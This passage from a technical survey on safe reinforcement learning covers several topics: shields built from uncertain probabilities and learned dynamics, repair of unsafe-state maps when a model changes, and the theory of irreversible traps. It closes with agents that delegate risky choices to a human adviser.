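When the camera is imperfect, the shield has no proof that covers the whole run. It calculates the risk after an action by assuming that the agent will know its state from then on, so it could still let the aircraft enter the fog.

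The guarantee for a single step also depends on the calibration images matching those the aircraft will see. Images taken at random positions may show the aircraft near the edge more or less often than images taken while a shield is steering. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new images with the shield in use, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave this for future work. Even with matching images, the coverage is an average, so sets for a hard-to-recognise position could miss the true state much more than 5% of the time.

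The conformal shield uses only the latest image, whereas a belief support also accounts for where the agent could have been before. Combining the two would produce smaller sets, but if one set missed the true state, later sets might miss it too.

### Probabilities known only within limits

Suppose engineers watch the robot cross the Bay 50 times and it ends up on the Edge five times. Their best estimate of the risk is 10%, but the true value could easily be higher. The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard statistical method, gives a range that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. With 95% confidence, the ranges for an observed rate of 10% are:

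| Crossings observed | Ended on the Edge | Range for the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3.3% to 21.8% |
| 500 | 50 | 7.5% to 13.0% |
| 5,000 | 500 | 9.2% to 10.9% |

A model with such ranges describes a whole set of possible Markov decision processes. To be safe in all of them, the planner assumes that an opponent chooses the worst probabilities within the ranges. If 𝒫(s, a) contains the permitted probability distributions for action a in state s, the update for the lowest achievable risk becomes

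V(s) = min over a in A(s) of ( max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) )

The strict and probabilistic definitions are both special cases of this formula. If each probability range shrinks to a single value, the formula becomes the ordinary average over outcomes. If every range runs from 0 to 1, the opponent puts all the probability on the worst outcome, as in the strict definition.

Usually the ranges limit the opponent, because the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose crossing can also leave the robot on a Rim, where it has a 50% chance of falling whatever it does:

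| Outcome of crossing | Risk from there | Range | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0% | 70% to 90% | 82% | 70% |
| Rim | 50% | 5% to 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Edge | 100% | 2% to 15% | 8% | 15% |

To find the worst case, the planner first gives each outcome its lowest probability. These lowest probabilities add up to 77%, and the planner assigns the remaining 23 percentage points to the most dangerous outcomes first. It adds 13 points to the Edge, which brings it to its maximum of 15%, and the other 10 to the Rim. The worst-case risk is 0.15 × 50% + 0.15 × 100% = 22.5%, compared with 13% under the best estimates. With a risk threshold of 15%, a planner would accept crossing if it used the best estimates but reject it if it used the ranges.

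### Robust shields built from samples

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a shield that uses these worst-case risks. If all the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows stays within the risk threshold. The guarantee still holds if the probabilities change between steps, as long as they stay within their ranges.

All the ranges have to be right at once, which makes each one wider. For an overall confidence of 95% in a model with 10,000 transitions, each range must have at most a 0.0005% chance of being wrong.

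Outcomes that never appear in the data cause another difficulty. If none of 50 crossings ended on the Edge, the true probability could still be as high as 7.1%. More such crossings would lower this figure but never bring it to zero. The designer can solve the problem by listing the possible outcomes in advance, or by assuming that any possible outcome has some minimum probability. If the minimum is 5% and the lower limits for the observed outcomes already add up to 96%, another outcome is impossible because the total would exceed 100%.

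The researchers tested both approaches in six environments, taking between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state from a simulator. They compared them with a shield that was given the exact probabilities and one that used the best estimates as if they were exact. In Pacman, for example, the player had to collect coins while keeping the risk of meeting a ghost within 5%. The shield could ignore the coins, which left a model with 4,624 states.

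The robust shields met the risk threshold in every environment where the researchers could build them. The shield based on best estimates often failed to meet it with small and medium numbers of samples, although agents using that shield often earned high rewards. With more samples, the rewards under the robust shields approached those under the shield built from the exact probabilities.

These measurements are only a rough check, because each experiment had three repetitions and each evaluation used just 15 runs, so a single failure means a failure rate of 6.7%. The main evidence that the robust shield is safe is the proof, while the experiments show the trade-offs of guaranteeing safety.

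With few samples, planning for the worst case could prevent the agent from doing the task at all. In a version of Pacman where the player's moves sometimes slipped, the ranges were initially so wide that no policy could meet the 50% threshold in the worst case, so building a robust shield required more data.

### Learned dynamics with error bounds

For a machine that moves continuously, the engineers may not know the equation of motion. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, learn it from recorded steps. They combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts both the next state and how uncertain the prediction is. From this they calculate an error bound ε such that

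P( |prediction − true next state without noise| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

for each state variable, where δ is a small chance that the bound is wrong.

They then divide the continuous states into cells and calculate a range for the probability of moving from each cell to each other cell. These ranges allow for prediction errors, random disturbances and the unknown position within the cell. The result is an interval model like the one above.

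Suppose a corridor has cells 1 m wide and a pit that starts at 6 m. The robot is in the cell from 3 m to 4 m, and the learned model predicts that it will move forward by 2 m, with an error of at most 0.2 m. It may end up anywhere between 4.8 m and 6.2 m, so it may reach the pit. With cells half as wide, moving forward would be safe from the cell between 3 m and 3.5 m, because the robot could get no farther than 5.7 m. Narrower cells therefore reduce unnecessary caution, but they make the model larger.

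Reed and Lahijanian derive their error bound by assuming a limit on how irregular the true motion can be. They also assume that disturbances have a maximum size. If a disturbance could be arbitrarily large, a machine that runs forever would eventually leave any limited region.

Their shield removes actions until no combination of the remaining ones exceeds the risk threshold. They describe it as maximally permissive, but Heck and colleagues' theorem rules out such a shield in general. In the earlier example with three states in a row, their procedure would block the first risky action and allow the second. This would prevent the agent from taking only the first risk, even though doing so would stay within the threshold.

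#### The satellite test

The main test used a realistic simulator of a satellite that photographs the Earth. The satellite had 35 modes of operation, including pointing at the sun to charge, sending data and photographing various targets. It failed if its power fell below 20% or its reaction wheels, which turn it, spun too fast. The researchers recorded 125,000 steps in each mode and divided six state variables into 51,450 cells. Building the interval model took 17 hours, and computing the shield from it took less than five minutes.

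The shield had to keep the risk of failure within the next two one-minute steps below 5%. It could guarantee this for 59.6% of the cells, and for 20.4% no action could meet the limit. In those cells, the shield kept the least risky action. When the researchers required the satellite to remain safe forever, the algorithm found no safe action. They suspect that the six variables leave out too much, such as the direction in which the wheels spin.

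In a simulation, 1,000 satellites chose modes at random for up to ten orbits. All survived with the two-step shield and all failed without it, usually because they ran out of power. Random choices are a weak comparison, since a trained policy would probably have learned to recharge. Still, the shielded satellites survived for many hours even though the shield's guarantee covered only two minutes.

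### When no permitted action is left

More samples can narrow the ranges in a model, but making a range ten times narrower takes about a hundred times as much data. Samples of dangerous actions are also hard to collect safely without a good simulator, and a simulator introduces its own errors.

An agent that cannot tell where it is needs a better sensor or an action that reveals more, and data about probabilities does not help it. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, an agent with a short range of vision has to escape a faster robot, and it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. A planner that works with belief supports can plan the scan before the agent reaches a place where it needs to know its exact position. The conformal shield cannot do this because it treats each image separately.

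Designers can also lower the required confidence. In the taxiing study, 95% coverage left the aircraft with more allowed actions than 99.5%, but the sets could miss the true state ten times as often. Which setting is better depends partly on what the aircraft does when the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues suggest taking another image, going straight, halting or calling a human operator. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually halt safely, so high coverage mainly delays it. In flight it cannot halt, and the least risky action may be the best it can do.

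## Replanning when the model changes

A map of unsafe states applies only to the model it was built from. On a long mission, the world may not behave as the planner expected, but not every surprise makes the map wrong. For example, the model already includes the possibility of a delay in the Tunnel, so a robot delayed there needs at most a new schedule. But if the robot finds that it can no longer go back from the Bay, the model is wrong, and the map may be too.

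### Events that the model includes

Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, study agents whose models include events, which are changes the agent does not cause. After each action, any compatible set of events may occur, or none. In one test domain, an underwater vehicle collects samples while ships pass through, and a ship that moves onto the vehicle's cell destroys it. In the other, an agent walks across platforms, some of which shrink and then disappear, killing the agent if it is still standing on one.

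They call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end. An agent in such a state can wait indefinitely and still have a way to reach the goal. Standing on a large platform next to solid ground is unsafe in their sense because waiting there can be fatal, but it is safe in the sense defined earlier because the agent can step off in time.

Their agent replans only in safe states. It crosses the unsafe states between them with robust plans, which are fixed sequences of actions that work whatever events occur. To find a robust plan, the planner tracks the facts that events might have made true or false by each step. It accepts an action only if events can't have made any of its preconditions false. In the simplest ship problem, the vehicle needs five steps to cross a ship's lane and the ship needs eight to get there, so the crossing is robust.

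If no robust plan reaches the goal, the planner looks for an ordinary plan with at most one unsafe action in a row, then at most two, and so on. The agent carries out as much of this plan as is certain to end in a safe state, then observes where the ships or platforms are now. If it cannot safely carry out even the next action, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state on the plan. If there is none, it waits.

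Chrpa and colleagues ran each method 100 times on six problems from each domain. The table shows the lowest and highest number of successful runs:

| When the agent replans | Ship problems | Platform problems |
|---|---|---|
| When its next action is impossible | 49 to 98 | 1 to 24 |
| After every event | 47 to 93 | 0 to 15 |
| When danger is close, by retreating to the nearest safe state | 80 to 100 | 83 to 100 |
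| Only in safe states | 100 | 100 |

Replanning more often did not make the agent safer, because a new plan that ignores future events can be as dangerous as the old one. A planner that computed a full policy for all combinations of events solved only the simplest ship problem within 30 minutes.

The method relies on experts to specify which states are safe. It also fails when safe states are too far apart. For example, no fixed sequence of actions can cross three shrinking platforms in a row, although an agent that looked at the platforms after each step could cross them. An agent using this method would wait forever, but it would not come to harm.

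### When the model is wrong

Suppose rubble blocks the way from the Bay back to the Yard. The Fall is still the only failure state, because the rubble has not changed what counts as harm. But crossing is now the only action in the Bay, and it may lead to the Edge, so the Bay becomes unsafe and the unsafe region grows from two states to three. The Yard is still safe because the robot can take the Tunnel, but going short is now a fault that a shield has to block.

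A robot with the old map will still enter the Bay, because the map marks it as safe. Once there, it cannot go back, and its shield does not let it cross. The shield's proof guaranteed at least one permitted action in every safe state, but that guarantee depended on the model.

The car's map can go out of date in the same way. If a fault cuts the car's braking from 5 to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 80 m instead of 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. At that speed and 60 m from the wall, the value d − v²/(2a) falls from 20 to −20, so the state changes from safe to unsafe although the wall has not moved. Even if the car brakes at once, it hits the wall four seconds later at 10 m/s.

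The failure set usually stays the same when the model of the dynamics changes. It changes only if the hazards change, for example when someone builds another wall, or if people forbid something new. A constraint learned from demonstrations can become outdated when the dynamics change, because it reflects what the demonstrator's machine could do. A map computed for a range of models, such as any braking between 2.5 and 5 m/s², remains valid as long as the true model stays within that range.

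Agents often discover such errors too late. The robot learns about the rubble when it tries to leave the Bay, and a driver may learn that the brakes are weak only when a wall is near. Testing the brakes on an empty road reveals the fault when there is nothing nearby to hit.

### Changes that enlarge the unsafe region

Three kinds of change can add states to the unsafe region but never remove any:

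- An action gains a possible outcome.
- A state loses an action.
- A state joins the failure set.

Adding an outcome to an action cannot improve its worst outcome, and removing an action from a state cannot improve the best action available there. Conversely, removing outcomes or adding actions can shrink the unsafe region but never enlarge it. Some changes have both effects. Moving an obstacle, for example, adds some failure states and removes others.

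After an enlarging change, every state that was unsafe is still unsafe, so the planner can keep its old marks and continue the backward propagation from them. In the example, the Edge, the Fall and the action of crossing already have marks. The planner deletes "go back". The Bay then has no unmarked action left, so the planner marks the Bay and then "go short", which leads there. The Yard still has an unmarked action, "go long", so the propagation stops.

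Because the planner never has to mark the same state twice, a long series of enlarging changes takes little more total work than one computation on the final model, apart from entering the changes themselves.

### Changes that shrink the unsafe region

Old marks can be wrong after a shrinking change, and checking them one at a time may not reveal the error. Suppose the rubble is still there, but engineers fit a ramp that always lets the robot climb from the Edge to the Bay. The robot can now cross without ever falling. If it lands on the Edge, it climbs back and tries again, so both states are safe.

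A planner that rechecks its marks would not notice:

| State | Actions | Why the old mark seems correct |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Slide to the Fall, or climb to the Bay | The Fall and the Bay both have marks |
| Bay | Cross to the Depot or the Edge | The Edge has a mark |

The Bay and the Edge each keep their mark only because the other is marked, even though the robot would no longer be forced from either one to the Fall. Value iteration goes wrong in the same way when it starts with a value of 1 in every state.

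The planner has to erase every mark that might depend on the change and then derive the correct ones again:

1. Erase the mark on the state or action that changed.
2. Erase the mark on every action that may lead to an erased state, and on every state with an erased action, except failure states. Repeat until there is nothing more to erase.
3. Mark each erased action again if it may still lead to a marked state, mark any state that then has no unmarked action, and continue the propagation from there.

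In the example, the Edge has gained an action, so the planner erases its mark. It then erases the marks on crossing, the Bay and "go short". The Fall and sliding keep their marks. None of the actions that lost their marks leads to a state that is still marked, so the planner restores no marks, and the unsafe region is now only the Fall.

If the change affects a large part of the model, erasing and rederiving may take more work than starting again. But an update that shrinks the unsafe set is rarely urgent, because the old map is too cautious but still safe, and the robot takes the Tunnel until the update is finished. An update that enlarges the unsafe set is urgent, because the old map permits actions that may lead to failure.

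### Restarting a continuous calculation

Reachability solvers for continuous systems have a similar asymmetry. They normally start from h, the function that marks the failure set. In *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019), Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues instead start from the old model's value function, which may be closer to the new solution.

They prove that the final result never classifies an unsafe state as safe, whatever the starting function. The result is also exact if no starting value is below the true new value. An enlarging change always meets this condition, because the old values were at least as high as the new ones. If the starting values are too low, the calculation may get stuck with an unsafe region that is too large, like the marks on the Bay and the Edge.

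The solver does not always get stuck. When the car's brakes fail, it starts from d − v²/10 and correctly arrives at d − v²/5. After a repair, it starts from d − v²/5, which is too low for a moving car. But a car that brakes fully comes to rest, where both formulas equal d, so the solver recovers the correct value.

Herbert and colleagues found that restarting from the old values was 1.6 times faster than starting from h in the examples they tested. These included a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables, whose mass and disturbances changed. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) uses the same kind of restart when the agent learns more about its disturbances, controls, obstacles or model parameters.

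### Repairing a route and repairing a map

Robots have long used algorithms that repair a route when they discover an obstacle. One of the best known is D* Lite, which Sven Koenig and Maxim Likhachev published in 2002. It searches backwards from the goal and stores an estimate g(s) of the cost of reaching the goal from each location s. If c(s, s′) is the cost of moving to a neighbouring location s′, then away from the goal the estimates should satisfy

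g(s) = min over s′ of ( c(s, s′) + g(s′) )

When a cost changes, the algorithm puts the locations where this equation no longer holds into a queue. It repairs them only until it has found the cheapest route from the robot's current position, so it can reuse most of the earlier search.

D* Lite resembles backward propagation, but it can miss a state that has become unsafe. Suppose the short route through the Bay also has the lowest total edge weight. D* Lite assumes that each move has one outcome, so it would treat crossing as a move to the Depot. If rubble then blocks the way back, the Bay becomes unsafe, but D* Lite repairs nothing because the route from the Yard to the Depot doesn't use the blocked way.

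#### Local updates as the robot explores

*An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for updating a vehicle's safe set as it explores. The method treats everything the sensors have not yet seen as an obstacle. As the vehicle discovers free space, the failure set can only shrink, so the last safe set stays valid while the computer works on the next one. Any route planner can control the vehicle until it reaches the boundary of the safe set, where a safety controller takes over.

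The local update works on a list of grid points:

1. Put the newly discovered free points and their neighbours on the list. Set the values of the free points to h and keep the old values elsewhere.
2. Update the values on the list for one short time step.
3. Remove points whose values did not change, and add the neighbours of those that remain.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car that had to drive around an unknown obstacle. The table shows the average time for one update, with the range across two route planners:

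| Sensor | Full recalculation | Restart from old values | Local update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 46 to 52 seconds | 12 to 26 seconds | 0.6 to 0.9 seconds |
| Laser scanner | 21 to 25 seconds | 4 to 6 seconds | 1.1 to 1.2 seconds |

The result can be too cautious because this is a shrinking change, but the local method wrongly excluded only 0.2% to 0.5% of the states. The safety controller intervened more often with the camera because the camera's narrow field of view left more of the surroundings unknown.

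Bajcsy and colleagues also used the method with a planner guided by a neural network that took camera images as input. In a simulated building, the robot hit a door when it used this planner alone. With the safety controller, it turned on the spot to see more, then drove through the doorway. A real TurtleBot using the same planner ran into a chair without the controller and reached the goal with it. These runs show that the method can work with a learned planner, but they are too few to measure how often it fails.

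The guarantee assumes that the sensors are perfect and obstacles do not move. If someone pushes a chair into space the robot has already seen, the failure set grows, and the last safe set may no longer be safe. In the TurtleBot test, the researchers mapped the building in advance and revealed only the part in the camera's view, which avoided delays and errors from mapping during the run.

### Calculating only the next decision

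A planner can avoid map repairs by not storing a map. The online shield of Könighofer and colleagues builds a small model for each action available at the next decision, including all the ways other agents might move in the meantime. It discards old results, so a correction to the model takes effect from the next decision the shield analyses. This suits environments that change often or are too large to map.

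The approach does not guarantee that the analysis will finish on time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the agent can wait and the average time between decisions is longer than the analysis takes on average. If every state requires a decision, the shield has almost no time for its analysis, and the models it analyzes, which are otherwise small, become very large.

The shield's limited horizon can also prevent it from detecting the danger caused by a brake failure. With half its braking, the car at 60 m hits the wall after four seconds, so a shield with a three-second horizon would not detect the collision. And unless the shield receives a correction for the weakened brakes, recalculating with the old model will produce the same result as before.

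### Proving safety for unknown values

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) moves the difficult work to the design stage, when an expert proves that a formula keeps a machine safe for all permitted values of some unknown quantities. During operation, the shield only has to insert its latest bounds on those quantities into the formula.

One of their examples is a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. When the driver commands an acceleration u, the train's actual acceleration is

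a = θu + φ

where θ and φ are unknown. The shield has a lower bound θ_low on θ and an upper bound φ_high on φ. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is sure to slow by at least θ_low B − φ_high. At position x and speed v, it can stop in time if

x + v² / ( 2 (θ_low B − φ_high) ) ≤ e

Suppose B is 5 m/s² and φ_high is zero. With θ_low = 0.5, the shield assumes braking of only 2.5 m/s² and requires 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. If measurements raise θ_low to 0.9, it assumes 4.5 m/s² and requires about 44 m. Before letting the train accelerate, the shield also checks that the train could still stop after the next control cycle.

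Measurements are noisy, so each new bound has some chance of being wrong. The designer sets a safety budget, such as a total chance of one in a million, and each new bound uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are. Feng and colleagues prove that the probability of ever violating the safety condition is at most the original budget if the real system meets the assumptions of the proof.

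Averaging more measurements gives a tighter bound, because the margin for noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n equally weighted measurements. But the software must not choose measurements after seeing their results, because an agent that kept only the most favourable ones would overestimate its braking ability. For a similar reason, it must not reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

The method can also handle a quantity that varies along the track, such as its slope. If the slope's effect on acceleration changes by at most k per metre, a measurement at one point also bounds the effect at another, but the bound is looser by k times the distance between them. Nearby measurements are more informative, but including distant ones too reduces the noise. The agent can learn how to make this trade-off, because the proof holds for any choice made without seeing the measured values.

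These updates can only enlarge the safe set. That is reasonable if θ is a fixed number that the shield gradually learns. But if ice halves the braking after the shield has raised θ_low to 0.9, the bound is false and the proof no longer applies. The designer has to start again with looser bounds and a new budget. Feng and colleagues do this at the start of each episode when they train an agent in a series of different environments.

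### Learning the probabilities during training

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* presents a shield for agents whose designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The software counts the outcomes while the agent learns and turns the counts into a range for each probability. In the standard setup, it recalculates the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if its worst-case risk of failure within the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

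Early in training, the ranges are so wide that almost no action qualifies. A shield that blocked every unfamiliar action would prevent the agent from collecting the data that could show the action to be safe. The researchers therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of steps and choose any action at random, which means the shield cannot guarantee safety during training. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments.

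In one environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. Without a shield, its final policy failed in 40.1% of runs. With the adaptive shield, it never failed but earned a reward of 5.12 instead of 9.57. In another environment, the agent visited checkpoints near a gravity well. The adaptive shield reduced failures from 99.2% of runs to 3.9%. With a shield given the true probabilities, the agent failed in 4.5% of runs but earned more than twice as much reward. These figures are averages over 100 repetitions.

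The shield was less successful in an aircraft task, where the final policy failed in 8.3% of runs. The agent had found an imperfect route early in training, and the shield kept it on that route because less familiar ones had wider ranges and so appeared more dangerous. In the task with the two roads, shortening the shield's horizon from 100 steps to 75 let the agent take the dangerous one.

Replacing a shield can disrupt an agent that has adapted to the old one. In three of the five environments, rewards dropped when the software first recalculated the shield, then recovered as the agent adjusted.

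The researchers assume the true probabilities stay the same. Suppose 90 of 900 crossings end on the Edge, and then the floor wears out and the risk rises from 10% to 30%. After another 100 crossings, the overall rate would be about 120 in 1,000, or 12%. To follow such a change, a shield would need to give less weight to old data.

Repeated updates can also weaken a statistical guarantee. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) start from a small set of states and rebuild the shield as the agent collects data. Their main guarantee applies when the set under test is fixed in advance. The guarantee no longer follows automatically if the software uses the same data to search for a set and then to update the shield repeatedly. They describe that version as a practical method that needs separate certification.

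### Before the new map is ready

When an agent discovers that its unsafe region may have grown, it needs a fallback policy because it can no longer rely on the old map. This is a known policy that keeps the agent in the safe set while it replans or waits for help. Feng and colleagues use full braking as the fallback policy for the train.

The fallback has to work under the new model too. If the robot's fallback in the Bay is to go back, the rubble makes that impossible just when the robot needs to do it. In the Yard, the robot can fall back on the Tunnel, which the rubble does not affect. Designers can look for such weaknesses by working out what each fallback depends on and which faults could disable it.

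Designers can also require that an agent always be able to stop safely, even if something fails. A car 60 m from a wall can stop from 24.5 m/s with full braking. If it must still be able to stop after losing half its braking, it can drive no faster than about 17.3 m/s.

Delay reduces the margin further. Suppose the car's braking deceleration halves while it is travelling at 20 m/s, and the planner needs one second to compute a new map. The car needs 80 m to stop if it brakes as soon as it detects the fault, but 100 m if it keeps its speed until the map is ready. A fallback is therefore most useful if it can start without waiting for the new map.

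*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) shows how a robot can use each intermediate result of a reachability calculation before the calculation finishes. If the calculation starts with a safe function, every later version is safe too. If it starts with an unsafe one, each update makes the function less unsafe, but the robot has no guarantee of safety until the calculation has corrected the error.

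It is better to replan where waiting is harmless. The underwater vehicle that Chrpa and colleagues describe does this by stopping outside the shipping lanes to see where the ships are. Choosing where to wait still depends on the model, since a ship could pass through a cell that no ship can enter according to the model.

Updating the model cannot make an agent safe if it is already in the new unsafe region. At 60 m from the wall with half its braking power, the car cannot avoid a collision, but braking as hard as it still can reduces the impact speed from 20 to 10 m/s. The robot in the Bay can either stay stuck behind its shield or take a one-in-ten chance of ending in the Fall by crossing. The corrected map comes too late for this robot, but the planner can use it to keep the next one from leaving the Yard by the short way.

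## When the agent does not know which states are unsafe

The methods described so far all start from knowledge they are given, such as a failure set, a list of each action's possible outcomes, or demonstrations by an expert who avoids the danger. An agent without such knowledge can learn what an action does only by trying it. This works as long as the agent can recover from its mistakes, but some mistakes are permanent.

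### Two environments with the actions swapped

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the problem with two environments. In the first, the agent starts in state s₁ and earns a reward of 1 each time it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to state s₂ and earns nothing from then on, whatever it does. The second environment is identical except that the effects of a and b are swapped.

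The state s₂ is a trap, which means that entering it permanently destroys long-run value. This definition depends on reward, so a trap may involve no harm. But if a designer gives the agent no further reward after a failure, every failure state is also a trap.

The agent's first action determines whether it gets trapped. If it chooses b with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability p when b is fatal and 1 − p when a is fatal. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so in at least one of the environments the agent loses about half the possible reward on average. The agent learns which environment it is in only after this action, when it is already either safe or trapped.

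Researchers measure such losses as regret, which is the reward the best policy would earn minus the reward the agent earns. A successful learner's average regret per step approaches zero over time. Kosoy's example shows that no learner can achieve this in both environments without prior knowledge or help.

An agent that does not know which states are unsafe faces what *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to lasting high reward or to disaster, so either ignoring it or trying it could be a serious mistake.

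### Assuming that mistakes can be undone

Most theoretical work on learning avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is reversible. Under this assumption, the agent can get from any state to any other, so a robot that falls down a stairwell can always climb out.

Another common assumption is that the agent learns in episodes and returns to its starting state after each one. Some researchers instead leave out the lasting effects of earlier mistakes when they calculate regret. A robot lying at the bottom of the stairwell then accumulates no further regret, because no policy could do better from there.

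Under these assumptions, trying everything makes sense. Kosoy points out that algorithms with good guarantees for broad classes of environments explore partly at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Neither assumption fits an agent that acts only once in the real world. Kosoy's examples are a spacecraft, surgery and rescue work. Engineers can restart a simulation as often as they like, but a simulation may omit the details that make an action fatal.

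### Why thorough exploration is fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a much weaker standard of success, asymptotic optimality, is dangerous. An agent meets this standard if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate), its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. An agent in a trap can still meet the standard, because it can do no better from there.

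The theorem applies to any event E. With probability 1, either E happens or it becomes inaccessible, which means that after some time the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring E about with even a small fixed probability. If E is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or left unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot unable to destroy itself would have lost much of its normal power to act.

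The proof assumes that the agent's expected future reward does not approach the maximum possible value. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption. An agent that knew it would receive nearly maximal reward forever could stop exploring.

To see why other agents cannot stop, suppose an agent has jumped off a high platform ten times without learning to fly and never tries again. Some computable environment matches the real one so far but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh jump. The agent cannot tell which of the two it is in, so it has to jump again to be sure of becoming optimal in either. The same argument applies after every further jump.

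An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every course of action repeatedly, as long as the opportunity keeps arising. If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 jumps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

The theorem depends heavily on requiring the agent to succeed in every computable environment, including those where the eleventh jump works differently from the first ten. An agent that considers such environments very unlikely has much less reason to keep jumping.

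### Safety that depends on a prior

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. It updates these probabilities as it learns, and explores only when the expected gain outweighs the expected loss. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers all computable environments, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. They consider this reasonable.

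In one example, an agent can choose action 0, which always gives a reward of 0.5, or action 1, which gives no reward until some unknown step and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent's prior assigns a 50% chance that action 1 never gives a reward and a 25% chance that it does so from the start. Rewards lose 10% of their weight with each step. Trying action 1 once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it, so the agent should explore. If action 1 still gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will is below 1%. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent should stop trying it.

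However, a different prior can lead the agent into a trap. In Kosoy's example, an agent that is 99% sure that b is the fatal action will choose a. If it is wrong, it enters the trap before it has any evidence to correct its belief. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, likewise note that AIXI's prior determines whether it avoids traps or steers into them.

A good prior has to contain knowledge about danger. Kosoy argues that people already have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but that much of it is intuitive and hard to express mathematically. She therefore proposes that the agent learn it from a person while it works.

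### Delegating to an adviser

In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either choose its next action itself or delegate the choice to an adviser. The adviser's action has the same effect as if the agent had taken it, and the agent observes both the action and the result.

Kosoy sets two conditions for the adviser:

- The adviser never takes an action that reduces the highest achievable long-run value.
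- In every state, the adviser has a probability greater than some fixed ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

Such an adviser may take unavoidable risks. On the slippery floor described earlier, every move could end in a fall, but the adviser could still take the robot through the Tunnel because no other route had a better long-run outcome. It could not take the robot across the Bay, because going back would preserve more value.

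The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment works and how the adviser behaves in it. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of time, choose a hypothesis at random according to its current probability.
2. In each state, propose an action that is best under this hypothesis and that the adviser would take there with a probability above ε.
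3. Delegate if any remaining hypothesis implies that the adviser would never take the proposed action. Otherwise, take it.
4. Update the probabilities after each observation, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

If the agent discards the chosen hypothesis partway through an interval, it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, or delegates if none does.

The test works because a suitable adviser takes only safe actions. If the adviser might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, and the true hypothesis is among them, the action is safe. The agent can therefore recognise a safe action before it knows exactly how the environment works. Shields for agents that are unsure of their current state use a similar test.

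In Kosoy's two environments, the agent needs to delegate only once. The adviser would never take b in one environment and would never take a in the other, so neither action passes the test at first. If the adviser takes a, the agent can rule out the environment in which a is fatal and take a without delegating from then on.

#### How much the agent loses and how often it delegates

Kosoy states her bounds in terms of a discount factor γ, which determines how much less a reward is worth with each step of delay. An agent with discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Leaving out constant factors, the bounds are:

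average regret per step ≲ (1 − γ)^(1/4)

number of delegations ≲ (1 − γ)^(−1/4)

If the planning horizon grows 10,000 times longer, the bound on average regret falls to a tenth and the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold. The bound on the share of steps on which the agent delegates therefore falls to a thousandth. The bound on delegations holds with high probability.

Kosoy's agent can do much better than its adviser, because it learns from the adviser which actions are safe and then works out for itself which of them are best. If every action is safe, for example, an adviser that chooses at random meets both conditions, but an agent that always delegated to it would keep earning a mediocre reward.

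The agent has a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis, after which its test no longer proves an action safe. It cannot keep every unlikely hypothesis, because it might then have to keep delegating. The bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so ten times as many hypotheses make the bounds more than 30 times larger. The proof also requires finite numbers of states and actions, and the designer has to fix the planning horizon in advance.

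Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee for environments with no limit on the number of states. Mentee is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero. The proof does not require the mentor to be close to optimal.

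### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

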